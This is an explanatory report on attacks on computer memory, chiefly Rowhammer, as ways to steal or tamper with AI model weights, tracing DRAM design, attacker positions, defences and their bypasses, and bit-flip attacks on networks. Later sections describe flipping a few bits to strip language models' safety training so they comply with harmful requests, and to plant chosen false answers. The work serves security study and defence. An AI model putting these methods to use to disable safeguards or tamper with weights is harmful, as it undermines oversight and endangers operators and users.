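# Attacks on computer memory as a way to steal or tamper with the weights of frontier AI models

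## Where model weights sit in memory, and who could reach them

Attacks on computer memory read or change data in a machine's memory chips. They matter for artificial intelligence because of the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds a copy of the weights can run the model, retrain it or sell access to it without paying for the original training. In 2024 OpenAI described weights as sequences of numbers in a file or series of files, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. Laboratories guard these files with passwords, access rules and encryption, but while a model runs, its weights also sit in memory chips. Since 2014 researchers have published ways to read or alter the contents of such chips without a stolen password. Whether an attack on memory alone could copy or alter a frontier model, one of the most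 capable of its day, depends largely on where in a server the weights lie unencrypted and who can get near them there.

### From storage to the GPU

A laboratory can keep its weights encrypted on disk at all times. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes how the key could reach the machine that needs it. A separate service holds the key. The program that will run the model sends this service an attestation, a hardware-signed report identifying the machine and its software. If the service accepts the report, it returns the key in a form that only that program can open. The program then copies in the encrypted files and decrypts them inside a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from everything else.

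Weights have to be decrypted somewhere, because running a model means multiplying by their actual values. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on numbers that stay encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that it was not yet mature enough for the scale and speed of AI models.

In an ordinary server, the central processor (CPU) reads the weights from storage into main memory. The weights then cross PCIe, the standard link between a CPU and its add-in devices, to the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does nearly all of a model's arithmetic. Each GPU has its own memory, where the weights stay while the model is in service. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that the serving software loads the weights once, when the service starts, and that the GPU then reads them on every pass through the model without changing them, perhaps for millions of requests.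 Copies of the same weights also sit on many machines at once, often in data centres that belong to another company.

Between decryption and use, the weights are therefore in plaintext (unencrypted) in main memory, on the PCIe link and in GPU memory. In confidential computing (CC) mode, a hardware setting meant to hide data from the machine's own operator, the CPU encrypts what it writes to its private part of main memory, and the CPU and GPU encrypt what they send each other. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) state in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of CC mode on NVIDIA GPUs, that code and data must still end up in plaintext in GPU memory for the GPU to work on them. Jain and colleagues explain that decrypting every read would slow the GPU too much. CC mode restricts who may read GPU memory but leaves the stored data unencrypted.

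Jain and colleagues estimate that CC mode also adds roughly 10 to 20 percent more delay. They say most models in service run without it, which leaves those models' weights in plaintext in all three places.

### How DRAM holds a bit

Main memory and GPU memory are both DRAM, which stores each bit as the presence or absence of a small electric charge. The charge leaks, so the chip would lose its contents if circuits didn't repeatedly read every cell and write the same value back, a process called refresh.

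The cells lie in a grid of rows, which are grouped into banks. According to *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), a row of GPU memory holds one or two kilobytes, and a bank holds between 16,000 and 32,000 rows. To fetch even a single byte, the chip opens the whole row, copies it into a buffer and sends the part that the GPU asked for. Only one row in a bank can be open at a time, so the chip must close that row before it opens another in the same bank. The memory controller sends a refresh command about every 1.9 microseconds, and each command recharges a group of rows. Covering the whole memory takes 8,000 or 16,000 commands, so each row is recharged at least every 16 or 32 milliseconds. Lin and colleagues measured a refresh period of 22 milliseconds on an NVIDIA A6000.

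DRAM stores each bit as an electrical charge that must be refreshed regularly. If a program opens one row of memory often enough between refreshes, the electrical disturbance can drain cells in the next row and change their values, a fault called Rowhammer. Because the program never accesses the row that changes, restrictions on who may write to that row don't prevent the change.

Manufacturers sell DRAM in three main forms, and the form determines who can reach the wires. DDR, the main memory of servers, comes on modules that plug into sockets on the motherboard, so anyone who can open the case can pull a module out. GDDR is graphics memory, with chips soldered onto the circuit board around the GPU. Gaming cards use it, as do workstation cards such as the A6000, some of which cloud companies rent out. HBM (high bandwidth memory) is a stack of DRAM layers, typically four to sixteen high,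 that sits beside the GPU inside the same sealed package. It moves far more data per second, over a connection at least 1,024 bits wide for most stacks, compared with 32 bits for a GDDR chip. The wires that carry its data never leave the package.

The three are more alike than their packaging suggests. Lin and colleagues note that GDDR and HBM have a similar architecture inside the chip, with the same leaking cells arranged in rows and the same kind of refresh.

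### How page tables keep programs apart

A server or GPU often runs several programs at once, each with its own private set of memory addresses. When a program uses an address, the hardware looks it up in a page table, which gives the real location of each block of memory, or page, that the program may reach. A program has no address for memory that its table leaves out, so it cannot read or write that memory.

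GPUs follow the same scheme. The driver, the system software that manages the GPU, builds separate page tables for every process (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *GPUBreach*) and keeps them in the GPU's own memory. One entry commonly covers a two-megabyte page, which holds about two million weights at one byte per weight.

The page table is itself stored in DRAM, so it is open to the same faults as the data it protects. If a bit in an entry changes, the entry points to a different location, and the hardware cannot detect the error. A fault that can only change bits may therefore let an attacker read memory as well. On an A6000, *GPUBreach* used a flipped bit in a page table to gain access to all of the GPU's memory and read out the weights of a language model.

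### Copying a model and altering one

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. The H100 GPUs that Gu and colleagues worked with have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so the weights alone would need thirteen of them, leaving little room for data from users' conversations. Servers usually hold eight such GPUs, so the model would not fit in one machine.

Published figures for real models are consistent with the example. Mistral AI's *Mistral-Large-3-675B-Instruct-2512* describes a French model with 675 billion weights and recommends a server with eight H200 GPUs for the eight-bit version, which puts about 84 gigabytes of weights on each GPU. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, which anyone may download. According to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the download is 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits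 per weight. Developers of closed models rarely publish such figures, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of mid-2025 at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights.

A thief needs nearly all of the weights. They are arranged in layers, each of which feeds the next, and a copy with a layer missing produces nonsense. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one token (a word or piece of a word), but the selection changes from token to token, so a thief who copied only the weights used for one answer would probably have a model that failed on the next. Sending a terabyte out over a connection of one gigabit per second takes more than two hours, which gives the owner some chance to notice.

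Serving software stores weights in large contiguous blocks and reads them in a regular order. Jain and colleagues argue that this regularity alone lets a thief work out which stolen bytes belong to which layer. They propose scrambling the layout to make theft harder, but accept that someone who controls the host's operating system could undo the scrambling.

Tampering with weights is a much smaller job than stealing them. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number, with a few bits, called the exponent, setting its scale. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.1 into roughly 6,500, which then dominates the sums it enters. Lin and colleagues cut the accuracy of image-recognition models by between 56 and 80 percent with a single flip of this kind on an A6000. The five models they tested were old and tiny compared with a frontier language model, so the result shows that one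 flipped bit can be enough, but not how often it would be.

Theft is also harder to undo than tampering, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Running a model doesn't change its weights, so the owner can detect tampering by comparing them with the original, and reloading the file removes any change made only in memory. But a tamperer doesn't have to smuggle anything out, and a subtle change could go unnoticed until someone checks.

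### Four positions for an attacker

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, grades the protection of weights from SL1 to SL5 by the strength of the attacker it should stop. The attacker's position is a separate matter, since a well-funded state might work from any of four positions and a criminal with a rented account from only one.

The most distant attacker is the co-tenant, who runs ordinary code on the same GPU as the victim, without special rights. Some clouds share a GPU among several users, either in turns or at the same time, and page tables are the main thing that keeps those users out of each other's memory. This position seems somewhat artificial for a frontier model, because an operator whose model fills a dozen GPUs has little reason to rent out the capacity left on them. But a compromised program that the laboratory itself runs on the GPU would be in the same position.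 Jain and colleagues add a customer who shares no GPU with the victim but uses an accelerator on the same high-speed network, which they think could read the memory of other accelerators there. This attacker resembles the co-tenant, but hardware access rules are what keep it from the weights.

A host operator controls the operating system, the firmware and the hypervisor, which divides a machine among its virtual machines. The operator may be an employee of a cloud company or an intruder with the same powers. The hardware of an ordinary server doesn't stop the operator from reading the weights, and CC mode exists largely to prevent this. In the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe for NVIDIA's version, the operator can, among other things, watch and alter traffic on the PCIe link, replace the GPU's firmware or assign the GPU to a different virtual machine.

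Someone with brief physical access, such as a technician or anyone who handles the machine on its way to the data centre, can open the server's case, unplug parts and put a device between them. They can reach the DDR module sockets and the PCIe slots, but not the inside of a GPU package. How much they gain depends heavily on whether the data on those connections is encrypted, and on whether the hardware can detect data that has been changed or replaced with an old copy.

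The last position is that of an attacker who can open the chip package and probe the HBM inside. Jain and colleagues group this with devices on the PCIe link as one kind of physical access, but the two require very different skills and equipment. Gu and colleagues list probing the HBM as outside what CC mode should withstand. They write that dense layers of wiring and protective material make it difficult, with a high chance of destroying the chip. An attacker who succeeded could read the weights in plaintext even with CC mode on.

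How much the co-tenant could do to a frontier model depends on the kind of memory. Frontier models run mostly on HBM, the memory in server GPUs such as the H100 and H200, but researchers have demonstrated most GPU Rowhammer attacks on GDDR6, the generation of graphics memory in the A6000. The latest, *GPUThor* (2026), also targets GDDR6. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar report on their GPUHammer project site that they flipped bits on the A6000 but not on another GDDR6 card or an A100 with HBM. They could test only a few GPUs because the memory is soldered in place and cannot be swapped like a DDR module, so the A100 result is weak evidence that HBM is safe. *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues, 2023) reports bit flips in six chips of HBM2, an older generation, on laboratory test boards. Those boards gave the researchers direct control of the memory, which a co-tenant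 on a working GPU does not have.

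## Bit flips in ordinary server memory, 2014 to 2025

Researchers flipped bits in the main memory of ordinary computers years before anyone did so on a graphics card. Main memory holds a model's weights mostly while they are on their way to the GPU, but it also holds the operating system and the page tables, which control who can read those weights. Manufacturers responded with extra refreshes, error correction and a redesigned generation of memory, and researchers got past all three on at least some hardware.

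### Why opening a row disturbs its neighbours

The cells in a row of DRAM share one wire. The chip raises the wire's voltage to open the row and lowers it to close the row, and each swing makes cells in adjacent rows leak charge slightly faster. A single swing does no harm because the next refresh restores the lost charge, but many thousands of swings between refreshes can drain the weakest cells so far that the chip misreads them.

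*Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014), the first academic study of the fault, explained why shrinking memory cells makes it worse. A smaller cell holds less charge, so less leakage can change its value. Cells packed closer together also interact more strongly, and manufacturing is less uniform at small sizes, which leaves more unusually weak cells.

The standard measure of Rowhammer is its threshold, the smallest number of row openings that flips a bit. *From Fleet to Lab* (Taneja and Qureshi, 2026) puts it at about 140,000 for chips from 2014 and 4,800 for chips from 2020. The later figure counts openings of each of the two rows next to the victim, or 9,600 in all, so the threshold fell roughly fifteenfold. Thresholds for DDR5, the current generation of server memory, have stayed between 5,000 and 12,000. An attacker can open rows in one DDR5 bank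 up to 620,000 times before every row has been refreshed, which is many times these thresholds.

Mutlu (2026) reports in *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* that existing device models do not explain all the main patterns in measured bit flips, such as their direction and number. In 2023, researchers described a related effect, RowPress, in which keeping a row open for a long time disturbs neighbouring rows, so far fewer openings are needed to flip bits. A defence that only counts openings would underestimate this effect, though Taneja and Qureshi note that the memory controller can deal with it by closing rows sooner.

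### From reliability fault to security breach

Intel had seen Rowhammer failures by 2012, according to *Rowhammer* (2026), a review by Cojocar and Leong, two of the company's security staff. The public learned how common they were from Kim and colleagues, who tested 129 memory modules made between 2008 and 2014 and produced errors in 110 of them. All the modules from 2012 and 2013 failed, and the earliest faulty one dated from 2010, according to the team's *RowHammer* (2016). Between 83 and 88 percent of the modules from each of the three manufacturers were affected.

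Kim and colleagues warned that the Rowhammer fault broke the separation between programs. Most people still treated it as a reliability problem, according to the abstract of the 2015 conference talk *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges*, listed in InfoconDB. Bits flipped more or less at random, so building an attack on them seemed impractical.

In March 2015 Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used products, published *Exploiting the DRAM rowhammer bug to gain kernel privileges* (Seaborn and Dullien, 2015). Seaborn and Dullien tested a selection of laptops and found that some of them flipped bits. They reported that on a vulnerable machine running Linux, a program without special rights used bit flips to change entries in the page tables. The program could then write to its own page table, which gave it access to all of the machine's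 physical memory.

An attacker who can run an unprivileged program on a server starts with no more access than a co-tenant. Gaining control of the kernel, the core of the operating system, gives that attacker the powers of a host operator, including the ability to read the weights. Seaborn and Dullien worked on laptops and did not study AI, so their result shows that this route exists but not how easily it would work on a laboratory's servers.

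### Target row refresh

Kim and colleagues had already proposed a fix: whenever a row opens, the memory controller would refresh the neighbouring rows with some small probability. Opening a row thousands of times would then almost certainly trigger a refresh. But the controller is in the processor and has only the external row numbers. These don't show which rows are neighbours, because manufacturers rearrange rows inside the chip and replace defective rows with spares, as Cojocar and Leong explain.

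Manufacturers put their own defence, target row refresh (TRR), mostly inside the memory chip, where the real row layout is known. TRR counts how often some rows are opened and gives an extra refresh to the neighbours of those opened most often. By the time DDR4 became the standard server memory, some makers were advertising chips as free of Rowhammer, according to *Uncovering In-DRAM RowHammer Protection Mechanisms* (2021), and many practitioners believed them.

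But a chip has little room for counters. Taneja and Qureshi calculate that on memory with a threshold of 3,000, a tracker that misses nothing needs 416 entries per bank and has to search all of them every time a row opens. TRR tracks far fewer rows. *TRRespass* (2020) showed that an attacker could still flip bits by keeping more rows busy than TRR could track. This worked on 13 of 42 recent DDR4 modules, including some from each of the three main manufacturers, Samsung, Micron and SK hynix.

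Less than two years later, there was little reason to think the other 29 modules were safe. In November 2021 a team led from ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, released Blacksmith, which varied the timing of its memory accesses in ways that TRR handled badly. It flipped bits on all 40 of the DDR4 modules the team tested. The 2021 study of protection mechanisms showed how the manufacturers' undisclosed TRR designs chose which rows to refresh, and bypassed those designs in all 45 modules it examined.

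Refreshing a row can disturb its neighbors, because a refresh opens the row. Half-Double, an attack Google described in 2021, flipped bits two rows away from the hammered row, with help from TRR's refreshes of the row between.

The makers' secrecy about TRR gave it some protection, because an attacker first had to find out how a particular chip behaved. That protection is probably shrinking. In *AI Agents Can Defeat Security by Obscurity for Rowhammer Defenses* (June 2026), Saroiu, Wolman and colleagues used AI agents to attack seven Rowhammer defences that had too few resources to track everything. The agents found ways to flip bits, or to make the defences stall the memory, however much they were told about the designs. The researchers conclude that nobody should count secrecy as a layer of defence.

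### Error-correcting memory

Servers normally use ECC memory, which gave their owners another reason for confidence. ECC memory stores extra bits so it can correct one wrong bit in each protected block and detect two. An attacker who flips bits more or less at random should therefore mostly cause corrected errors or a crash, and either would show up in the server's logs.

ECC was built for accidental faults, though, and an attacker can choose which errors to cause. In 2019, a team from VU Amsterdam published ECCploit, an attack on DDR3 servers with AMD and Intel processors. The team reverse-engineered the processors' error-correction functions and showed that some combinations of bit flips would go undetected. They also found that ECC made attacks considerably harder. Lucian Cojocar, who led that work, also wrote Intel's 2026 review with Leong, and they still recommend ECC as one layer among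 several.

DDR4 servers with ECC seemed safer because they also had TRR. No one published a complete attack on them until August 2025, when ECC.fail appeared at the USENIX Security conference. ECC.fail flipped bits on Intel servers with SK hynix DDR4 modules without crashing the machines, then altered a public key in memory so that the server accepted messages the key's real owner had never signed. Of the attacks in this period, ECC.fail used servers most like those that data centres ran, although it covers only one memory maker and two generations of Intel processor.

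### DDR5

DDR5 refreshes its rows twice as often as DDR4, corrects some errors inside each chip, and has better TRR. For some years nobody could flip bits in it. ZenHammer, from ETH Zurich in 2024, was the first attack to do so, but only on one of ten modules, in a machine with an AMD Zen 4 processor. It also flipped bits on seven of ten DDR4 modules with AMD's Zen 2 processors and six of ten with Zen 3, where researchers had previously had little success.

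*Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026), an attack that ETH Zurich and Google announced in September 2025, ruled out for SK hynix the possibility that the one vulnerable module in ten was just an unlucky specimen. The researchers reverse-engineered the TRR in SK hynix chips and found far fewer blind spots than in DDR4, spread over many refresh intervals. An attacker therefore had to stay in step with the refreshes over thousands of intervals, which Phoenix did by resynchronizing whenever it fell out of step.

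Phoenix flipped bits in all 15 DDR5 modules that the team tested. Antipov (2026) reports in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки* that the attack took full control of the operating system in 109 seconds on a desktop PC with an AMD Ryzen 7 7700X and default settings. According to Tom's Hardware, neither the ECC inside the chip nor the ECC in the server stopped it. All the modules came from SK hynix, which the team chose because it was the largest maker and each analysis takes a long time. The team did not test DDR5 from Samsung or Micron.

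At about the same time, *ρHammer* (2025) used a different method to attack DDR4 in recent Intel machines, but it produced no flips on the DDR5 modules it tested. DDR5 is clearly harder to attack than DDR4, but a failed attempt is poor evidence that a module is safe.

The immediate remedy is to refresh memory more often, but Marazzi and colleagues measured an 8.4 percent slowdown when they tripled the refresh rate. AMD instead uses a stricter refresh mode, which recent firmware turns on by default on some Ryzen desktop boards. Antipov does not report how much this mode slows the system, and notes that no one had confirmed a Rowhammer attack outside the laboratory by October 2026.

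### Counting every row

All these defences guess which rows are in danger, or try to repair the damage afterwards. In April 2024 JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, added per-row activation counting (PRAC) to DDR5. PRAC removes the guessing by giving every row its own counter, which the chip keeps in the DRAM itself, so it doesn't run out of room as TRR does. Saroiu's *Six Years of Rowhammer* describes Panopticon, an earlier proposal by Microsoft researchers, as a defence inside the DRAM that needs no other new hardware.

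The counter goes up each time its row opens. When it reaches a limit set by the manufacturer, the chip alerts the memory controller. According to *JENGA* (2026), the controller carries on as normal for 180 nanoseconds, then sends one, two or four commands that give the chip time to refresh the rows at risk. The counters include these refreshes too, which matters because the Half-Double attack exploited refreshes. The controller sends the commands only when the chip needs them, which *Understanding the Security Benefits and Overheads of Emerging Industry Solutions* (2024) describes as an advantage over an earlier scheme that sent them at regular intervals.

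PRAC slows memory even when nobody is attacking, because the chip has to update a counter every time it opens a row. Taneja and Qureshi put the slowdown at about 8.4 percent, the same as from tripling refresh in the Phoenix tests. Woo, Qu and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Mitigations Backfire* that the timing of PRAC's pauses can leak information to another program, and *JENGA* used the pauses to disrupt systems that must respond within fixed deadlines.

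Few servers probably had PRAC by late 2026. Google helped write the standard, and in September 2025 its *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* stated that existing DDR5 systems lacked PRAC and that later versions of DDR5 and LPDDR6, a low-power memory, would support it. In July 2026 Cojocar and Leong still called it optional. Taneja and Qureshi expect DDR5 modules without adequate protection to stay in use for more than a decade, because large cloud companies have begun reusing modules from retired servers in new ones.

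Some companies have built their own defences instead of relying on memory makers. Microsoft put one in the memory controller of its Azure Cobalt 200 cloud processor. It tracks a small number of rows and switches to random refreshes when there are too many to follow. Taneja and Qureshi argue that switching between the two modes leaves a weakness. They calculate that an attack could succeed in about a second, compared with an average of 13 years if the defence used random refreshes alone. They had to estimate the settings, which Microsoft has not published, and did not test an actual processor, so the deployed version may be stronger. Still, Microsoft had described its design in unusual detail, and outside researchers found a fault in a part that its engineers had declared safe.

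### Relying on a single defence

In July 2025 Lin and colleagues announced the first bit flips on a discrete graphics card. AMD, which sells cards with the same type of memory, pointed its customers to ECC. That was sensible advice, but relying on ECC alone was risky, because ECCploit had already defeated it on DDR3 and ECC.fail would defeat it on DDR4 a month later.

TRR was no better as a sole defence. Its designs were secret, and Cojocar and Leong acknowledge that outsiders have difficulty checking protections that are entirely inside the memory. Customers had only the manufacturer's assurance and the lack of a published attack to rely on, and attacks on DDR4 were published once researchers examined it closely. By mid-2025, graphics memory had received much less scrutiny than DDR4 had by 2020.

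Google judges that encrypting memory offers no valuable defence against Rowhammer unless the hardware also checks cryptographically that nobody has changed the data. Cojocar and Leong similarly argue that confidential computing cannot depend on protections in the DRAM alone.

In 2025, an operator with valuable weights was safer assuming that a determined attacker who could run code on the same machine could eventually flip some bits. Keeping other people's programs off the machine would have done more to stop that attacker than choosing a better memory module. If one of the operator's own programs were compromised, though, this would not have helped, and a second defence that did not depend on the memory would have had to stop the attack.

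## What flipped bits do to a neural network, 2019 to 2026

An attacker who can flip a few bits in a server's memory still has to flip ones that affect the model's output. A model with a trillion weights takes up several trillion bits, and flipping almost any one of them makes no visible difference to its answers. However, there are rare bits where a single flip can reduce the model to gibberish. Researchers have studied these bits since 2019, first in small image-recognition networks and more recently in language models with up to 70 billion weights.

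### How far one bit can move a weight

Many models store their weights in FP16, a 16-bit format that works like scientific notation with powers of two. One bit holds the sign, five hold the exponent, which sets the scale, and ten hold the fraction, which supplies the digits. If a weight is 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016, an ordinary size), flipping its last fraction bit changes it by about a thousandth of its value. Flipping its top exponent bit adds 16 to the exponent, so the weight becomes 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

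BF16, another common 16-bit format, has eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 128 to the exponent, so the same weight becomes 2¹²², or about 5 × 10³⁶. A weight of exactly 1 becomes infinity, and the program running the model may stop with an error.

INT8 has no exponent. It stores a weight as a whole number of steps from −128 to 127, and the software records the step size separately. Flipping the top bit changes the weight by 128 steps. If one step is 1/256, a weight of 2⁻⁶ is four steps, and flipping its top bit turns it into −124 steps, or about −0.48. The weight is now 31 times larger in magnitude and has the wrong sign, but other weights in the same layer may be just as large.

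Most random flips do nothing noticeable because a layer adds up thousands of products of weights and inputs, and a small error in one product barely changes the sum. Most bits can cause only small errors. In FP16, ten of the sixteen bits hold the fraction, and flipping one changes the weight by at most half. Shrinking a weight to almost nothing also usually does little harm, which is why engineers can delete many of a model's weights to make it run faster. But a flip that raises a weight from 0.016 to 1,024 makes it dominate its sum, and the wrong result feeds into every later layer.

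### Image-recognition networks, 2019 and 2020

Earlier research had suggested that networks tolerate errors in their weights. In one experiment, random errors in 2,600 of an image model's 2.5 million weights reduced its accuracy by no more than 5 percent. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, looked for the worst damage a single flipped bit could do. They tested 19 image models with between about 20,000 and 138 million weights in FP32, a 32-bit format. Every model had at least one weight in which flipping a single bit reduced the model's accuracy by more than 90 percent. In most of the models, 40 to 50 percent of the weights had a bit whose flip reduced accuracy by more than 10 percent. With 32 bits per weight, that means roughly one random flip in 70 would do serious damage, a far higher rate than the earlier experiment suggested.

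The proportion of vulnerable weights is close to half because many networks replace negative sums with zero before passing them on. A weight that becomes hugely positive sends very large values to the next layer, whereas a hugely negative one usually produces a harmless zero. When Hong and colleagues let negative values through in one small model, the share of vulnerable weights rose from 50 to 99 percent. Their figures for the five largest models are estimates from samples of 20,000 weights, because testing every bit of the biggest would have taken about 942 days.

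The team also simulated a cloud server on which the attacker and the victim shared memory. A single Rowhammer flip could cut accuracy by up to 99 percent even if the attacker knew nothing about the model, and some attacks worked without any control over where the flips landed. Every later attack in this section requires more of the attacker, but the largest model the team tested had only about 1/20,000 as many weights as Kimi K3.

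Hong and colleagues suggested low-precision formats as a defense, because these cut the share of vulnerable weights in a small digit-recognition model from 50 percent to between 1 and 2 percent. But a few months earlier, *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) had shown that an attacker who chooses several flips can get around this protection. In an 8-bit version of ResNet-18, a standard image model with about 93 million bits of weights, 13 chosen flips reduced accuracy from 69.8 to 0.1 percent, while 100 random flips reduced it by less than one percentage point. The researchers simulated the flips, and the attacker needed a copy of the weights to work out which bits to change.

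In *DeepHammer* (2020), Yao, Rakin and Fan then flipped bits in real memory, reducing twelve small networks, most of them for image recognition, to random guessing with between 2 and 24 flips each. The attacker again needed a copy of the weights, and also a record of which memory cells in that machine would flip and in which direction, because a chosen bit could be flipped only if it was placed in a cell that would flip the right way. Later simulations often leave out this limit, so their flip counts are best cases for the attacker.

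### Making a language model useless

Language models have hundreds of times more weights than these networks, and many researchers expected the extra weights to make them more robust. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) describes an early test by another group that seemed to support this. The group flipped 500 sign bits in a language model with 1.8 billion weights, and its accuracy on SST-2, a test of telling positive text from negative, stayed at 94 percent. But a sign flip leaves a weight's size unchanged, so this was a mild form of damage.

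In 2024, the attack GenBFA disabled a language model with only three well-chosen bit flips. *SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack cut the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, an eight-billion-weight model stored in INT8, from 67 percent to zero on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Guessing would have scored 25 percent, so the model was no longer giving usable answers. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 12.6 to about 470,000.

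Guo and colleagues tested SBFA on seven models with between 1.7 and 14 billion weights. In BF16, a single flip cut every model's MMLU score from between 53 and 77 percent to zero. INT8 was slightly more robust. When the researchers attacked only the INT8 weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 tests. Gemma 3 12B, the most resistant model, still scored 43 percent on SST-2 after seven flips.

The flips in SBFA kept each weight within the range of the other weights in its layer, so the damage did not depend on the extremely large values in the FP16 and BF16 examples. A flip chosen using MMLU questions also reduced accuracy on other tests. Two models' accuracy fell to zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and to around half its original level or a little less on an easy science test.

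Bits that can ruin a model on their own are still extremely rare. Qwen3-14B has about 237 billion bits in BF16, and Guo and colleagues found 40 that could each push its MMLU score below chance when flipped. They tried only the 100 most promising candidates, so the real number is probably higher, but a random flip would be very unlikely to hit one. The scores come from 100 test questions and the best of three runs. Taking the best run is a fair way to show what an attacker could achieve, but it overstates the typical damage.

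Other attacks leave the model running but waste the operator's money. *BitHydra* (2025) reports that one to four bit flips made language models keep writing until they reached the 2,048-token limit on more than 90 percent of prompts. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) produced endless output in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Many very large models, including Kimi K3, are of this kind, but Xu and colleagues had tested only models that use all their weights for each token.

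### Damage that is harder to notice

An operator will quickly notice a model that writes gibberish and reload it, so an attacker who wants the damage to last must keep the output looking normal.

Xu and colleagues tried to make models give wrong answers in fluent text. In five models with 3 to 32 billion weights, they changed 50 bits in the INT8 versions and 100 in the versions with four bits per weight. In INT8, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 65.7 to 7.6 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 94.7 to 9.1 percent for QwQ-32B, the largest model. Asked for the tallest mountain in the world, the damaged Llama model answered in an ordinary sentence that it was Mauna Kea in Hawaii.

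The evidence for fluency is weaker than it appears from these numbers. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate how natural the answers sounded, and the Llama model's rating on GSM8K fell only from 66 to 63 out of 100. But they told GPT-4o to be "as generous as possible" and to ignore whether the text made sense. When they asked the same damaged model for the boiling point of water, it replied that it was looking for a simple answer and hoped for something like 0.7 degrees. A user would probably realise that something was wrong.

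*PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) targeted the safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It tested ten open models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, all in FP16. Before the attack, the models complied with an average of about 9 percent of 159 harmful requests. After 5 to 25 simulated bit flips, they complied with 80 to 98 percent, depending on the model, while their accuracy on ordinary tests fell by an average of only 2.3 percentage points.

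Larger models were no harder to compromise. Llama 3 70B, the largest in the study, complied with 98 percent of the requests after 18 flips. More elaborate safety training helped slightly. Models with only the simplest kind needed 5 to 20 flips, while the others needed 13 to 25.

The altered models still seemed to recognise harmful requests, even though they answered them. Earlier research had found a pattern of internal activity that appears when a model is about to refuse, and most other ways of defeating safety training suppress it. Coalson and colleagues found the pattern almost unchanged in their altered models. A monitor that watches for it might therefore still catch harmful requests, although the team did not test one.

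In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) made three models with 8 or 14 billion weights give chosen false answers to two questions, such as naming William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States. This took between 3 and 14 flips, in both BF16 and INT8. False answers that the model was already somewhat likely to give were much easier to plant. For Qwen3-8B, Harrison took one flip, while the Japanese first name Sakiko took eight.

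The attack did more damage beyond its target than the paper's description of it as precise suggests. After four bit flips, Qwen3-8B in INT8 scored 48 percent on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 36 percent after thirteen. Xu and colleagues had measured 70.9 and 74.8 percent for undamaged versions of the same models. The two teams may have run the test differently, so the comparison is rough, but a routine quality check would catch a loss this large.

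An operator may find damage harder to notice when a model acts as an agent, taking a series of steps with other software, because one changed step can alter the outcome. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026), the first study of this case, describes two places in the series that chosen bit flips can affect.

### What the attacker needs

Most of these attacks have never flipped a bit in the memory of a running language model. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) divides earlier work into Rowhammer demonstrations and simulations, in which software changes the bits. GenBFA and SBFA are simulations, and SilentStriker also reports only simulated flips. These simulations show how a model behaves once certain bits have changed, but not whether an attacker could change those bits on a real server.

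Coalson and colleagues tested their attack in real memory, on the A6000 graphics card that Lin and colleagues had used to damage image models. Only ten bits would flip in the parts of memory they examined, and the attack used two of them. It still made five models with 7 to 13 billion weights comply with 69 to 91 percent of the harmful requests, while their ordinary accuracy fell by an average of 3.3 points. The attacker's program had to share the GPU with the victim's, and ECC had to be off. Coalson and colleagues say operators often leave it off because it can take up to 6 percent of the memory and slow the GPU by up to 10 percent.

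TFL also used Rowhammer to flip bits on a desktop with an old Intel processor and 8 GB of DDR3 memory. That much memory can barely hold the smallest of the three models in INT8 and can't hold the other two, and the paper gives no separate scores for the flips made in memory. The accuracy figures therefore probably come from simulation, and the memory test mainly shows that the DDR3 chips had millions of bits that would flip.

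For a closed frontier model, the harder requirement is a copy of the weights. All five language-model attacks, from GenBFA to TFL, start by searching a complete copy, which the attacker can do anywhere and with no time limit. *Invisible Hands* (2025) describes access to such a copy as the usual assumption in the field. A company that runs an open model such as Kimi K3 should assume that attackers have one. If an attacker has a copy of a closed model, the theft that most weight security is meant to prevent has already happened. The attacker could then do further harm by tampering with the weights the developer is running, for example to sabotage its service.

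An attacker can choose which bits to flip by using a closely related model instead of the target. Coalson and colleagues chose flips on one model and applied them at the same places in another. When the two models differed only in the last stage of safety training, the second complied with 70 percent of harmful requests. The figure was 49 percent when they shared an architecture and their original training but little else, and below 20 percent when they had even less in common. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) reports that flips chosen on a language model also work against image-and-text models built on it, cutting their accuracy by at least half in the combinations tested. A company that adapts an open model and keeps the result private is therefore more exposed than it may think, while a laboratory that has never released a related model is much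 less exposed.

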